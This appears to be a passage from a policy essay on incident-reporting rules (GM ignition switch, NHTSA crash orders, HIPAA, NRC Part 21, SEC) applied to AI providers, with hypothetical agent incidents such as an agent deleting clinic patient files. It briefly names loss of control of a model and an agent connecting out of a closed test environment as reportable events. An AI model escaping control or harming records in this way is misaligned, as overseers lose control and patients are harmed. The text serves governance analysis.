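The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move it from "run" to "accessory", which shut off the engine and the power steering. If the car then crashed, the airbags might not inflate.

#### 2002 to 2006

Prototype tests showed that GM's ignition switch turned more easily than the company's specification allowed, but the engineer in charge approved it in 2002, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. By 2004 employees, journalists and customers were reporting sudden stalls. Engineers took possible solutions to two committees that November, but neither committee acted, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

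In 2005 GM decided that the stalls were not a safety concern. It rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, and instead sent dealers advice on how to prevent the problem. GM could already have found a defect, since a car that loses power in traffic plainly puts people in some danger. But its engineers apparently did not connect the stalls with the airbags failing to deploy.

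In April 2006 the engineer in charge approved a stronger switch for new cars, but the part kept its old number. When colleagues later asked him whether the switch had changed, he said it had not. He afterwards said he did not remember approving the change. The new switch made later cars safer, but investigators could not find a difference that explained why airbags were failing in older cars and almost never in newer ones.

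#### 2007 to 2011

In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper named Young investigated a fatal Cobalt crash. He found five earlier complaints about stalling and GM's bulletin to dealers, and he concluded that the ignition switch had slipped and caused the airbags to fail. A team from Indiana University made the same connection that year. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

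That year a GM engineer who worked with the company's lawyers began tracking airbag failures in Cobalts. GM now had the trooper's explanation in one file and the pattern of failures in another. Investigators could also have taken apart an old switch and a new one to compare them, at almost no cost. GM's investigators never did, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. An outside expert eventually made the comparison for a lawyer who was suing GM.

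#### 2012 to 2014

By spring 2012, the GM staff investigating the airbag failures knew that the ignition switch could cause them, as did some supervisors and lawyers. GM did not tell NHTSA until about 20 months later. Prosecutors say that employees kept the inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, until GM was ready to explain the whole problem. During that time, dealers sold used cars that had the switch, along with certificates stating that the ignition met all safety standards.

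GM announced its first recall on 7 February 2014 and expanded it twice. By the end of March, the recall covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States.

### Deaths and penalties

By September 2015 GM had acknowledged that the ignition switch had caused 15 deaths. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that a compensation fund set up by GM had accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The fund counted more deaths, probably because it accepted a wider range of crashes and weaker proof of the cause. A company that had to report only deaths it had confirmed could have left out most of the deaths the fund accepted.

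GM admitted in its agreement with NHTSA that it had reported late, and it paid $35 million. The law allowed a penalty of $7,000 per car, which would have come to more than $15 billion, but capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. GM paid about $16 per recalled car, probably less than one visit to a garage would cost. Congress later raised the cap to $105 million, or about $48 per car for a recall of that size. Penalties have since grown. NHTSA announced one of $165 million against Ford for recalling cars with defective rearview cameras too late and providing incomplete recall information.

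GM's criminal settlement in 2015 cost much more. The company forfeited $900 million to defer charges of concealing the defect from NHTSA and of wire fraud. Under the agreement, an independent monitor also checked whether engineering analyses from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company (“GM”)*.

The charges covered only the period from spring 2012, after GM's staff had made the connection. No criminal charge covered the previous ten years, when GM could have made the connection but did not. The 2009 bankruptcy, in which the present company took over the business from the old GM, may also help explain this. Even so, the outcome may have given other companies another reason not to find out whether a product is defective.

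### Chosen ignorance or disorder

In March 2014 GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why its ignition switch recall had taken so long (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed over 41 million documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws* summarises his conclusion as pervasive "incompetence and neglect".

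Witnesses described habits at GM that let everyone avoid a decision. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to.

A 2008 GM training presentation also told employees to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective. An engineer who followed this advice could describe a failure accurately without using the word "defective", which might start the five-day deadline. GM's agreement with NHTSA required new training that expressly rejected such advice.

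Some of the evidence points to disorder. NHTSA also received the trooper's report in 2007, but two of its staff read it and missed the link, although they had no recall costs to avoid. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) mentions a safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park, and reports that GM's lawyers ignored warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages. A company carefully calculating its costs would probably have taken those warnings seriously.

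Critics think the report was too kind to GM. Valukas was the chairman of a law firm that worked for the company, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. The group's main evidence was that GM's senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect, and that GM's early warning reports to NHTSA had revealed deaths and injuries as early as 2004. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group counts 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled vehicles through 2013. The claims covered crashes of every kind, so most may have been unrelated to the switch, but GM had reason to examine them.

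Disorder explains GM's delay before 2012 better than deliberate avoidance does. No public evidence shows that a manager refused to compare the switches to avoid a recall. But GM had little reason to correct the disorder, because leaving the question unanswered cost it less in the short run than answering it. After spring 2012 the delay was deliberate, although the employees responsible may have seen it as preparation.

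Under its agreement with NHTSA, GM may not postpone a meeting about a possible recall because it has not yet identified "the precise cause of a defect" or found a repair. Most of the agreement expired after three years, but this commitment has no end date. It binds only GM, but Safety Research & Strategies reports that NHTSA's chief counsel, Kevin Vincent, gave car makers' lawyers a similar warning. He told them that a maker cannot delay a finding while a problem passes through several committees, or use legal privilege to hide what it knows.

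### Ten days to investigate a consumer product

The rule for household goods relies less on the company's own decision. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to report immediately once they have information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) explains in its regulations, 16 CFR part 1115, how the deadline works.

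1. The company must report within 24 hours of obtaining such information. The CPSC normally allows up to five days for information to travel from an employee who can appreciate its significance to the person responsible for reporting.
2. If the company isn't sure whether it must report, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.
3. After that, the CPSC treats the company as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found, whether or not it carried one out.

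The company should not wait until it is certain, and it can deny in its report that the product is defective.

If a similar rule covered the provider in the hospital example, the provider would have about two weeks to investigate from the Monday its engineer saw the batch of cancellations. After that, if rerunning the task would have made the same forty appointments disappear, the law would treat the provider as knowing this, even if its lawyer had stopped the test. Closing the ticket as "cause undetermined" would help the provider only if nobody could later show what the test would have found.

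Companies still report late under this rule. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for failing to report promptly that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people underneath it. It had received the first reports in December 2018. By the time it notified the CPSC, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects caught under the machine, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. When the CPSC publicly warned parents in 2021, Peloton at first replied that the treadmill was safe for people who followed the instructions. This resembles an AI company's claim that harm was caused by a user's misuse rather than by its product.

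The first criminal cases under the duty to report involved Gree, a Chinese maker of dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. In 2021 Gree agreed to pay $91 million, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to report. Two executives in California, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, had received several reports of the danger by September 2012 but did not tell the CPSC for at least six months, while sales continued. In 2023 a jury convicted them of failing to report and acquitted them of wire fraud and conspiracy. In 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison.

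Failing to report is a crime only if the failure is knowing and wilful, so prosecutors would find it harder to convict a manager who had never asked why the machines were burning. Imputed knowledge is therefore more useful for civil penalties than for criminal convictions.

### What delays a recall

GM and Gree are extreme cases, but larger studies also suggest that recall dates depend on more than engineering. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), Wowak, Ball and colleagues examined 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 companies from 2002 to 2013. For the most serious defects, companies with women on their boards decided on a recall 28 days (35%) sooner after learning of the problem. These companies may differ in other ways, so the directors may not be the reason. But such a large difference would be surprising if companies always announced recalls as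 soon as they had enough evidence.

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues found in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017) that carmakers generally took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. The makers may have delayed because they feared the news or because checking took longer. Either reason could also explain the late drug reports.

Investors can make early recalls more expensive. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) analysed 153 consumer product recalls and found that share prices fell more when a company recalled a product proactively than when it waited. The researchers suggest that investors took a proactive recall as a sign that the problem was serious.

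A carmaker could also limit the fall in its share price by delaying a recall until a competitor announced one. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. The first company in a cluster had a share-price fall up to 67% larger than those of the companies that followed. Some clusters may have innocent causes, such as a faulty part that several carmakers bought from the same supplier.

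However, Eilert and colleagues found that investors reacted worse to car recalls that were delayed. The results may differ because NHTSA publishes its investigations of cars, so investors may already know about the problem and want it resolved, whereas an early recall of a treadmill or toaster may be the first bad news they hear. If so, an AI company is in a worse position than a carmaker, because outsiders seldom know about an incident until the company discloses it.

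### Repairs that remove the evidence

To repair a million cars, a car maker has to ask their owners to bring them in, which makes the defect public. Until the cars are repaired, anyone can examine the faulty part, and the expert who compared GM's switches needed only an old one and a new one to do so.

A provider that runs an AI system on its own servers can replace the system overnight, and customers may not notice. GM's unannounced change in 2006 removed the fault only from new cars, but a software update removes a fault from every customer's system at once. Because nobody outside the company has a copy of the old version, the update also removes the means of showing that the fault existed. In the earlier model, the provider then gets much of the benefit of a repair without paying R.

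Car makers can now also send out a software fix without declaring a defect. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The next month Tesla sent its cars an update that helped them detect emergency lights, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA knew to ask why because it was already investigating, and its letter to Tesla stated that a maker must file a recall notice when it uses a software update to fix a safety defect.

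Quick updates are also good for safety, and a hospital would not want its provider to leave a dangerous agent running as evidence. The provider can update the agent quickly and still preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the old version first.

NHTSA can treat an order for replacement parts as a sign that a manufacturer knew about a defect. The nearest equivalent in software is the log of code changes, but the provider holds that log, and a new restriction among hundreds of routine changes is weak evidence that the provider knew of a defect. The provider of the hospital's AI system could say that its limit on cancellations was an ordinary improvement.

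A rule based on what a company "should have known" is also harder to enforce if the old version of the AI system is gone. In the X-car case, the government failed to prove a defect even though it could test the cars. A regulator that accused the hospital's provider of ignoring a fault would have to show what the engineer's test would have found, without being able to run it.

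## Triggers that do not wait for a causal finding, and what they cost

A law can require a company to report without waiting for it to decide what caused a harm. The trigger can be an observable event, someone's claim, a legal presumption, a hazard that has hurt nobody, or a rise in a measured rate. All five triggers weaken the incentive to leave the cause undetermined. But a company can still influence when each one applies, and the broadest would produce many reports of harm that the company's product did not cause.

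### Crashes soon after automated driving

The most developed event trigger for AI covers cars. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but needs an attentive driver.

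Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on an American public road within five calendar days of receiving notice of it if both of these are true:

- the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end
- someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed

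For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs towing afterward. The company does not have to decide whether the system was at fault.

A rule limited to systems in use at the moment of impact would miss a crash in which the car's software handed control back to the driver two seconds earlier. NHTSA defends the 30-second window in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) as allowing for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are driving. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds counts.

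An allegation can also trigger reporting under the order. A company has notice of a crash once it hears of one from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. NHTSA says it wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the order's reporting requirements. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, which, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, forced them to keep staff available at weekends even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also ended reports of Level 2 crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow, most reports of very minor damage, duplicate reports by several companies, and monthly confirmations that a company had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the time companies spend on paperwork fell from 31,319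 hours a year to 19,208.

In May 2026 NHTSA kept the amended order unchanged and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. Without that regulation, the duty ends in April 2028.

The reports have led to investigations. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns one that began in October 2024 and covered an estimated 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA examined whether the company's "Full Self-Driving" software detected when poor visibility impaired it and warned the driver. The agency could open the investigation without any finding by Tesla that the software was defective.

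### Tesla's late reports

The deadline under an event trigger still depends on when the company learns of the event. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla in August 2025 because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

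NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, sent to Tesla in October 2025, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late. NHTSA also asks about outages in the systems that search Tesla's vehicle data for crashes. Any company could exploit such outages by repairing its search tools slowly, since it would then receive less notice of crashes and have fewer deadlines to meet.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when its own data do not corroborate a complaint or lawsuit. Under the order, a company cannot wait to report until it has verified that a crash happened or that someone was hurt. A company that waited for its own data to corroborate the claim would be treating the order as if confirmation triggered the duty to report. NHTSA's question is not evidence that Tesla waited.

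Under the order, an allegation is enough to establish the crash, the death or the injury, but the order does not say that it is enough to establish that the system was on. Often only the manufacturer's data can show whether it was on. A manufacturer whose data are missing could therefore argue that it does not have to report the crash.

Companies also choose how to label their systems. NHTSA says some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. It treats this as a data quality problem, but the label now affects reporting duties, because companies have to report tows and minor damage only for automated driving systems.

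NHTSA can catch some omissions by comparing the reports with police records, news stories and drivers' complaints. An AI agent's mistake inside a customer's software rarely leaves such traces. An AI version of the rule could require a report when a listed harm occurs within a set period after a system acted on the person, record or machine involved. That period would be hard to choose, because a deleted allergy note might not hurt anyone for months.

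### Claims of death and injury

An older American rule requires car makers to tell NHTSA every quarter about deaths and injuries that others have blamed on a possible defect. NHTSA created these early warning reports under the TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000 after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers.

NHTSA considered these reports inadequate for automated driving. They arrive too late for investigators to examine a crash promptly, they do not show whether a vehicle had automation, and they leave out any death that nobody has yet blamed on the vehicle. Small manufacturers also do not have to report injuries.

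When an allegation is enough to trigger a report, a company cannot avoid reporting by declining to investigate, but it can decide that a letter does not count as a claim. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million for failures in its early warning reports. It had left out 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years, which it attributed to data errors and an overly narrow reading of what counted as a written notice. Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them, as happened with GM's reports before the ignition switch recall.

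A rule for AI could require providers to send a quarterly list of every claim that their systems caused a death or serious injury. OpenAI's list would include the lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT caused such harm, whatever the courts decide. The rule would work less well for agents, because people can blame a system only if they know it was involved. The patient on a blood thinner, for example, would probably have blamed the hospital.

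### Presuming the link

American health privacy law has to deal with harm that nobody may be able to trace. If a hospital sends a patient's chart to the wrong address, it may never learn whether someone misused it. Under the breach notification rule of HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, the hospital must presume that an improper disclosure is a breach. It can avoid notifying the patient only if it demonstrates a "low probability" that someone has compromised the information. It must consider at least four factors:

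- how sensitive the information is and how easily it identifies the patient
- who received it
- whether that person actually obtained or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

Before 2013, hospitals had to notify patients only if a disclosure posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced that test with the presumption because it thought some organisations had set the threshold higher than the department intended.

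An AI reporting rule could include a presumption that a system contributed to a serious harm if the system was active and able to cause it. The provider would have to report the harm unless its records showed a low probability of a link. Missing logs would count against the provider, whereas they help it when reporting is required only after a causal link is confirmed.

In the earlier model, a presumption rewards investigation more than an event trigger does. A company that does not investigate must report, at a cost of R. A company that investigates has a chance of 1 − p of clearing its system and avoiding that cost. It therefore investigates if

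p(B − A) + (1 − p)R > c

where A is again the extra cost of a report that admits fault. With the earlier figures (p = 0.3, B = 1, R = 5 and c = 0.2, with amounts in millions of dollars), the company investigates as long as A is below $12 million. Under the event trigger, it investigated only if A was below about $0.33 million.

However, the model assumes an honest investigation, but under this rule the company writes the assessment that excuses it from reporting. An engineer could stop investigating as soon as she had enough evidence to write "low probability". The privacy rule puts the burden of proof on the hospital, but officials can check an unreported case only if they learn of it and ask for the file.

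### Hazards that have hurt nobody

A hazard trigger requires a report when something dangerous has happened, even if nobody was hurt. American nuclear plants, for example, must report conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar rule in public health, under which countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. For AI, the paper proposes immediate reports when a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a model. It argues that the developer may see such an event without seeing the harm that follows elsewhere, and that the people who see the harm do not see what led to it.

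Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reported even if they cause no injury. They would choose other reportable events by how much a report is likely to change the government's understanding of risk. Their candidates include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skills in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would let regulators revise the list, because some events will become less informative once officials understand them.

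A company can manipulate a hazard trigger by denying that an event was a "near miss" or a "loss of control", since both labels are conclusions. Even Gomez and colleagues' framework partly depends on a causal finding, because its first question is whether AI was a causal factor. When they tested it on ten incidents, they excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, apparently because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

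Legislators can reduce this problem by naming observable facts as triggers, such as an agent connecting to the internet from a test environment that was meant to be closed. But a longer list of triggers takes more work to administer. NHTSA decided not to require reports of near misses on the road because they would add to companies' workload. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, would make near-miss reports voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). That would mean less work, but a company could then leave out its most embarrassing near misses.

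### A rise in the rate

When a harm is spread across many people, as when a chatbot slightly worsens many users' mental health, it may be impossible to identify any one incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that reports would become meaningless if the law always required them for such a harm, but that the harm would stay hidden if they were never required.

One proposed approach comes from finance, where banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would similarly report an abnormal rise in a measured harm without attributing any single case to its system. The FDA's rule for common events in drug trials works similarly.

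Suppose a provider's customers ask it to restore lost records an average of 40 times a week. If the requests are independent, the weekly number has a standard deviation of about 6.3, the square root of 40. The law could require a report when the number exceeds 59, about three standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would then trigger a report only about once in ten years.

The same limit would be slow to reveal a modest fault. If an update raised the average to 50 requests a week, the count would exceed 59 in only about one week in eleven. On average, customers would have made more than 100 extra requests by the time the provider owed a report. A provider with more customers could detect the same percentage rise sooner.

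The company can manipulate this trigger through its definitions and its baseline. If it recalculates the normal level every year, a slow increase may never exceed the limit. Gomez and colleagues therefore want agreed categories of harm first, then continuous measurement, and only then limits. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish only occasional studies, with figures for different but overlapping problems.

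Grouping incidents by cause would bring back the incentive not to confirm a cause. EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. An AI provider under such a rule could say that it had not established why ten agents failed, and so did not know that the failures shared a cause.

### One incident under six triggers

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient files. On the night of 1 March, 300 files disappear while the agent is working. A script from the clinic's storage company ran that night and could also have deleted them.

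The clinic notices the loss on 3 March and phones the agent's provider. On 5 March a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose allergy was recorded only in a missing file. The patient has a severe reaction and goes to hospital. The clinic tells the provider the next day. On 20 March the provider receives a letter from the patient, who has learnt about the agent from a nurse and blames it for her injury.

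| Trigger | Rule in this case | When the provider's duty starts | How the provider could avoid or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The provider has established that its agent caused serious harm | When it finds that the agent deleted the file, which may be never | Leave the cause undetermined |
| Event | A patient suffers serious harm after records vanish within a day of the agent working on them | 6 March | Avoid asking customers about injuries |
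| Allegation | Someone claims that the agent caused serious harm | 20 March | Treat the letter as a complaint about the clinic |
| Presumption | The agent could have caused serious harm, and the provider cannot show a low probability that it did | 6 March | Write a superficial assessment that blames the script |
| Hazard | More than 100 records vanish from a system the agent can edit | 3 March | Record the loss as several smaller ones |
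| Aggregate | Customers' requests to restore records exceed 59 in a week | At the end of the week, but only if enough other customers also lost records | Set a high baseline, or count requests differently |

Only the hazard trigger applies before the doctor prescribes the penicillin. A report on 3 March would probably not have protected this patient, whose clinic already knew about the loss, but it might have helped the regulator warn other clinics that use the agent.

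Suppose the storage company's script deleted the files. The event, allegation and hazard triggers would all have produced a report about an agent that did nothing wrong. Under the presumption, the provider could avoid the report by producing logs with no delete commands. If the agent deleted the files instead, the aggregate trigger would probably not produce a report, because the clinic's request to restore 300 files counts only once.

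### Uninformative reports

Jarow and colleagues at the FDA examined a random sample of 160 urgent safety reports from cancer drug trials and found that only 22 of them, or 14%, were informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). Companies still spent time writing the other 138, and other people had to spend time reading them.

This is evidence against vague triggers as much as against broad ones. The trial rule already requires evidence that the drug caused the event, which should have excluded many of these reports. But a company that is unsure risks trouble by not reporting, and very little by sending a useless report. An event trigger with precise conditions might reduce this defensive reporting, because companies would be less unsure about what to report.

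The incentive to report in a drug trial also differs from an AI provider's. A report about one patient in a cancer trial rarely threatens the drug, so there is little to lose by reporting it. AI companies may under-report incidents that make them look at fault and over-report trivial ones, so a regulator could receive too many reports and still miss the important incidents.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that overly inclusive criteria "risk drowning signal in noise". They also cite evidence that people often fail to report reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. They recommend starting with a narrow set of harms and revising it as reports come in.

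### What a chatbot's reports would contain

The numbers are much larger for a popular chatbot. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

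If the law required a report about each of these people, OpenAI would have to file 1.2 million reports a week. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from all the companies under its order, and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 60,000 full-time employees to write its reports.

A "harm after use" rule could instead cover only deaths by suicide within a week of such a conversation. The rate of such deaths is not public, so suppose one in 10,000 of these users dies by suicide that week. That would mean 120 deaths a week, or 6,240 a year. The number of these deaths that ChatGPT caused depends on how much it raises these users' risk. The table uses the earlier formula for the probability of causation and assumes that ChatGPT never prevents a death.

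| Relative risk among these users | Deaths caused by ChatGPT, out of 6,240 | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 62 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 567 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 2,080 | 33% |

An even broader rule might cover any suicide within a week of using ChatGPT for any purpose. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate, the rule would cover about 72,000 deaths a year. If ChatGPT carried a relative risk of 1.1 for users who showed signs of planning suicide and had no effect on anyone else, it would have caused fewer than 1% of those deaths.

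Even as a small share of the reports, 567 deaths a year would be a disaster. But a regulator that received 6,240 reports could not tell from them alone whether there would have been 6,240 or 5,673 without the chatbot's effect. It would need a comparison, for instance between users of two versions of the model, which is closer to an aggregate trigger. The individual reports would be more useful for finding conversations in which the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

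OpenAI would also not hear about most of these deaths, since it usually learns of one when a family, a journalist or the police contact it. The rule might produce a few hundred reports a year, mostly about people whose relatives read their chats. These would be a poor sample of the harm, but they would include cases that a confirmation trigger leaves out.

### Noise, blame and privacy

Critics of broad reporting duties expect them to create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure mandates can backfire and fail to produce useful information. He would limit reports to critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. Sidhu and colleagues describe the opposite view, that regulators should receive reports of all incidents and near misses, because harms that look insignificant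 individually can be severe when added together.

#### Fewer, shorter reports

One way to reduce the noise is to set a severity floor, such as NHTSA's $1,000 threshold for some minor crashes. But a floor can be too high. A cyberattack that distressed 10,000 people would fall far below California's threshold for catastrophic harm. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's approach to financial firms, which combines several lower thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

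Regulators can also let companies report less serious events in batches. NHTSA accepts monthly reports of lesser crashes of automated driving systems, and Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Batching saves time but can make patterns harder to see. The FDA let some device makers summarise certain injuries and malfunctions in reports that doctors and the public could not see, and ended the programme in 2019 after journalists revealed how many incidents it had hidden.

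Regulators can also read a random sample. If an official read 400 of the 6,240 reports and found dangerous advice in 9%, the true share would probably be between about 6% and 12%. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If only three of the 6,240 reports involved a new fault, the sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The official, not the company, would have to choose the sample.

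Short first notices reduce the cost of each report. NHTSA estimates that its whole order costs roughly 110 companies a total of about $2.4 million a year in labour, or about $250 per report. That is cheap compared with a car recall or an investigation of an AI incident, but it excludes the agency's own costs, which can be much higher. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a federal cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory incident reports.

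#### False blame

Reports can also damage the reputation of a product that caused no harm. NHTSA publishes its crash reports but does not collect the total distance that each company's vehicles drive, and it warns that it did not design the programme to compare technologies. A company may therefore have more reports because its cars drive more, or because they send back better data about crashes. If customers read the totals as a safety ranking, the incentive not to know arises even before anyone investigates a cause, because companies have a reason to collect less data.

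It would help to publish the amount of use alongside the number of reports, and to state clearly that filing a report is not an admission of fault, as the FDA's rule for drugs on sale does. Thierer also worries that reports would lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replies that a company could show it behaved reasonably by pointing to its part in safety monitoring and how it acted on what it learnt. Her argument is convincing for a company that fixed the problem, but if a company filed twenty reports and changed nothing, those reports would help the people suing it.

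#### Privacy

The privacy objection is strongest for chatbots. To find out whether a user died, OpenAI would have to link a private conversation about suicide to a real person and then follow that person outside the service. Many people might stop confiding in a chatbot that did this, including some it had helped. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

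A first notice could give only the date, the model version and the type of harm, while the company keeps the conversation in case an investigator has legal authority to see it. An aggregate report can contain even less, since a regulator can learn that a rate has risen without receiving anyone's messages. The clinic's provider could likewise report the loss of 300 files without naming any patients.

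## Deadlines, duties to investigate and protection for those who do

A company can report a harm on time and never find out why it happened. The provider in the hospital example could send a short notice about the bleeding, say that it is still investigating the cause, and never let its engineer run her test.

Legislators have several ways to make a company investigate, and each changes a different term in the earlier condition for investigating, p(B + qF − R) > c. The terms that matter most here are R (the cost of reporting a confirmed link), q (the chance that outsiders prove the link anyway) and F (the penalty if they do).

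### Sixty days to evaluate a nuclear part

American nuclear suppliers have to investigate possible safety problems even if no one has been hurt. *Part 21* (1977), a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers safety parts that depart from their technical specifications. A company that discovers such a "deviation" has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If the company can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days saying when it will finish.

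An unfinished evaluation therefore also leads to a report, so delay now avoids only the part of R that comes from admitting a hazard. The company must also keep every evaluation for five years, including those that found nothing wrong. NRC inspectors check that a finding of no hazard follows from the evidence.

The start date is easier to manipulate. Part 21 defines discovery as completing the document that first identifies the deviation, so an engineer who leaves her write-up in draft may delay the deadline. NRC staff found that some suppliers did not count a deviation as discovered until they had confirmed it and begun a formal evaluation, which in some cases delayed reports of serious hazards. The staff considered starting the 60 days when someone opens a problem report. The definition still refers to completion, although NRC's *RG 1.234* endorses industry guidance that clarifies the point.

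A company can also extend its evaluation by sending interim reports, and Part 21 sets no limit on how many. Ametek, a supplier of electrical equipment, sent one about two transformer models in December 2024 and another in March 2025, according to an NRC log. Nothing suggests bad faith, and the regulator at least knew about the problem.

Responsibility can also get lost between companies. A supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. Inspectors found suppliers that had emailed customers about a departure from the specification without identifying it as a deviation. A plant that finds a part harmless in its own pumps does not have to tell the supplier, even though the same part might be dangerous elsewhere. Similarly, a hospital could decide that an AI agent's mistake did no harm there and not tell the provider, which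 would then never check whether the mistake had affected its other customers.

Enforcement was weak for years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that the operators of at least 28% of American reactors did not normally report a defect unless it also met the rules for reporting events. Those rules generally required an actual loss of a safety function, so a defective pump with a working backup might not count. For at least eight years, the NRC had issued no civil penalties to plants for failing to report defects. The audit attributed the underreporting mainly to contradictory guidance, some of which the NRC had written, so the cause was probably confusion more than evasion, but F was still close to zero.

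### Reports on uncertain cases

Under Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers medical devices, a manufacturer that learns of a potentially reportable incident but is uncertain whether it has to report it "shall nevertheless submit a report" within the normal time limit.

Article 73 of the AI Act follows Article 87 closely but has no paragraph about uncertain cases. Adding one would largely settle the dispute over when a provider "becomes aware" of a serious incident, because a provider that did not know whether its system had led to a harm would have to report anyway.

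This rule also removes the benefit of doubt from R, but it does not apply to a manufacturer that is certain. A company could therefore decide on the third day that a nurse made a mistake, and stop investigating. That would replace an incentive to stay ignorant with an incentive to be confident too early. An inspector could at least ask what the company based its conclusion on, which is harder to do when the company has left the question open.

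### Deciding whether a cyberattack matters

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives a listed company four business days to disclose a cyberattack, counted from when the company determines that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Because a company could put off that decision indefinitely, the SEC also requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay". Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* notes that a company cannot use an open investigation as a reason to delay its report. If some details are missing, the company says so in the filing and adds them later.

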